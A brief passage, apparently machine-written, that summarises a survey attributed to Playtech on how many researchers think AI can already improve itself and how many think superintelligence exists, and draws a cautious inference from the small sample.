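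Playtech also reports that 26.2% of the researchers, about 27 people, thought AI can already improve itself with little human help. Only about six thought superintelligence exists, so at least 21 seem to believe that AI can already improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. These researchers evidently do not think that self-improvement leads to superintelligence immediately, though the sample is too small to represent the whole field.
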